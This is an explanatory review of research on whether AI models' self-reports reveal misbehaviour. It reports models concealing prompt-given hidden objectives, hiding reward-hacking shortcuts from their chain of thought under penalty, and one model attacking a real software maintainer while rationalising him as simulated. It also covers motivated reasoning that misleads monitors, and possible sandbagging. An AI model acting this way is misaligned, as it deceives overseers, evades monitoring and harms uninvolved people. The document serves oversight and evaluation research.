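In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a habit of admitting small errors carries over to matters a model has been told to lie about. They collected 385 school-level questions and fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answers correctly and confirms the answer when the user asks whether it was true. In the other half, it answers wrongly and then admits it. No conversation mentions hidden objectives.

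The researchers then gave the model long tasks of 20 to 150 turns. In some runs the prompt added a second objective and told the model to keep it secret. For example, as a travel assistant the model had to book every flight with one far more expensive airline, and as a tutor it had to get the user's email address. In control runs the model had only the user's task. After every run, the researchers asked the model the same questions. Answering honestly did not reduce its reward, but in the runs with a secret objective it broke an instruction.

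The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective, so its answers conveyed 0 bits of information. The fine-tuned model's answers had an average F1 score of 0.98, which combines the share of hidden objectives it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true. It made false admissions in at most 1 per cent of control runs. If there were equal numbers of hidden and control runs, these figures imply that it admitted about 97 per cent of hidden objectives and that each answer conveyed about 0.87 bits out of a possible 1.

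Hidden objectives may be much rarer outside the laboratory. If one model in 1,000 had a hidden objective and 1 per cent of the others falsely confessed to one, an admission would be true only about 9 per cent of the time, though it would still be a reason to investigate further. A denial would lower the chance of a hidden objective to about 1 in 33,000, provided that models with hidden objectives still confessed as often as they did in the experiment.

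The fine-tuned model disclosed less about what its objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and counted a detail as recovered if it came up in at least five of ten interrogations. They recovered between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task, compared with none from the original model. They also gave the model an innocent-sounding cover story to use if it revealed that it had a second objective. On three of the four tasks, this did not reduce the number of details recovered.

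The model revealed more when the questioning began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. Starting with an open question led to more denials and refusals. Questions about whether it had done harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives, partly because some of the objectives, such as booking expensive flights, were undesirable but not clearly harmful. Li and colleagues also suspect that earlier training had made the model less likely to call itself harmful.

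Fine-tuning made the model more honest under questioning without making it better behaved. It did not significantly change how often the model completed its hidden objectives or how often an automated monitor missed them. Confession training is also meant to improve honesty without improving behaviour.

The main limitation is that the hidden objective was written in the prompt. The model could confess by repeating text it had just read, and it did so whether or not it had carried out the objective. A model that acquired a goal through training might have no comparable description to repeat. Its goal might also give it a reason to resist confessing, whereas breaking an instruction to keep a secret may not set back anything a model is disposed to pursue.

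Models without this fine-tuning often do badly under similar questioning. Li and colleagues cite earlier tests in which o1, another OpenAI model, mostly kept denying harmful actions it had taken. The same GPT-4.1 went from admitting nothing to admitting almost everything, even though the instruction to keep the secret did not change. The apparent conflict in a prompt is therefore a poor guide to what a model will report unless we also know how developers trained it.

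### When an admission brings a penalty

Confession training raises the reward for an admission, but *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which an admission lowered it. The developers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but they accidentally applied the penalty to its *chain of thought* as well, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who counted only the admitted shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement.

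A model can avoid a penalty on admitted shortcuts by giving up the shortcut and the reward it would have earned, or by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning. If the grader cannot detect shortcuts the model doesn't mention, the model loses no reward by hiding them, however large the penalty is.

This is the closest these tests come to directly manipulating the conflict between a trained model and its overseers. When admitting shortcuts was penalized, the model's reasoning became less informative about them. But the penalty was accidental, and it changed the reward for mentioning a shortcut, not the goals the model pursued in its tasks. The result cannot show how informative the reasoning would be under a smaller or larger penalty.

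Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. Barak and colleagues similarly value the chain of thought because it is under no pressure except to help the model with its task. It can also reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about, whereas a confession mostly answers set questions. In their tests, monitors that saw confessions were often worse than monitors that saw the chain of thought at telling whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. However, confessions still work when a model writes no reasoning.

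### Correct answers that do not predict behaviour

A model with nothing obvious to lose can also answer truthfully and still tell evaluators little about how it will act. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes such a case. In July 2026 the institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had no part in the exercise, and it described the maintainer as simulated. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs.

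Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, with up to 16 changes indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. In some runs they let the model continue the task, and in others they asked it directly whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

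With about four changes, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as well as attempts. When the researchers also explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

The model's answers therefore changed with the evidence about the maintainer, but its behaviour stayed the same. The answers became more accurate about the maintainer, but they didn't help predict what the model would do next in these runs, because it attacked whether or not it would have called the attack harmful. An evaluator who relied on the answers could easily have concluded that the model would stop.

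The researchers asked the model about harm and scope, not about what it would do, so its correct answers were not false predictions of its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have affected the model's answers to direct questions differently from its behavior on long, difficult tasks. They could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

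Mythos 5's answers also became less accurate as the attack progressed. In the runs with all 16 changes, the researchers questioned it after each turn, and it answered increasingly often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the task. New evidence did not seem to justify this change. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed and found evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, no evidence either way in six, and evidence for a connection in one.

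Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. A model that was merely confused should sometimes err the other way. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the evidence supported it. That would explain the bias in its reports without a separate goal of deceiving evaluators.

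Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as a questioner. In the recreated incident, models explicitly reasoned at any point about harm to real people or systems in between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, which one of the company's monitors would probably have missed because the model's reasoning made its behaviour look acceptable. They recommend that evaluators take harmful behaviour seriously even when a model says it is in a simulation. In 0.76 per cent of its internal use, OpenAI has found signs that models thought they were in a simulation when the work was real.

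The institute's larger evaluation used 100 simulated exercises and eight models. It measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined how the models explained their behavior when they did not try.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
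| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harm or scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harm or scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The reasons in the last column come from the models' chains of thought. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both made no attempts, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so it might make an attempt if the attack were easier. An evaluator has more reason to believe this explanation than one about avoiding harm, because a model trying to look safe would have no reason to give it.

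The improvement in newer Claude models is harder to interpret. They raised the possibility that the exercise was a test of alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. Better alignment could explain the lower rates, but so could a greater ability to recognise tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison of answers and actions.

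The study has other weaknesses. Opus 5, one of the models under test, classified every model's behaviour and answers. The study covered only hacking exercises, and much of its evidence is text that the models wrote about themselves.

### Ordering the tests by conflict

The next table arranges the tests roughly by what an honest report cost the model.

| Test | Who received the report | Effect of honesty on the model | Result |
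|---|---|---|---|
| Confessions (OpenAI) | A judge model | Earned a separate reward | Unconfessed violations in 4.4% of trials |
| Questions outside the task (Järviniemi and colleagues) | Researchers | None stated | Often correct about harm, but Mythos 5 attacked anyway |
| Hidden objectives, after fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Researchers | Broke an instruction | About 97% admitted |
| Hidden objectives, before fine-tuning (Li and colleagues) | Researchers | Broke an instruction | None admitted |
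| Penalised reasoning (Dragan and Popa) | The training process | Lowered the reward | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The first and last rows fit the prediction that reports become less informative as honesty puts the model at a greater disadvantage, but the rows between them do not show a steady decline. Fine-tuning moved GPT-4.1 from one extreme to the other under the same instructions, and Mythos 5's answers did not predict its behaviour even though honesty had no stated disadvantage. The tests also used different models, questions and measures of truth, so the table does not show at what level of conflict reports stop being useful.

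To find such a level, researchers would have to train several versions of one model that differed only in how strongly they pursued an unwanted goal. They could then ask every version the same questions about facts they already knew, and measure how much information the answers contained. They would also have to check, without relying on the model's own reports, that the training had changed the goal by the intended amount.

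### How much weight outside evaluators give the evidence

Outside evaluators have begun to judge whether developers' evidence supports their claims about misalignment. In March, the evaluation group METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after seeing an unredacted version. In October it reviewed Anthropic's broader claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

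METR's best guess in the October review was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based partly on examples left out of the public version, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

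The review covers much more than models' self-reports, so it does not isolate their value as evidence. It does show an outside evaluator relying more on what models cannot do than on evidence that they are well disposed. This reduces the problem of conflicting interests but does not remove it, because a model can deliberately underperform on tests. The argument from inability also weakens as models become more capable, and evaluators will then have to rely more on evidence about models' dispositions.
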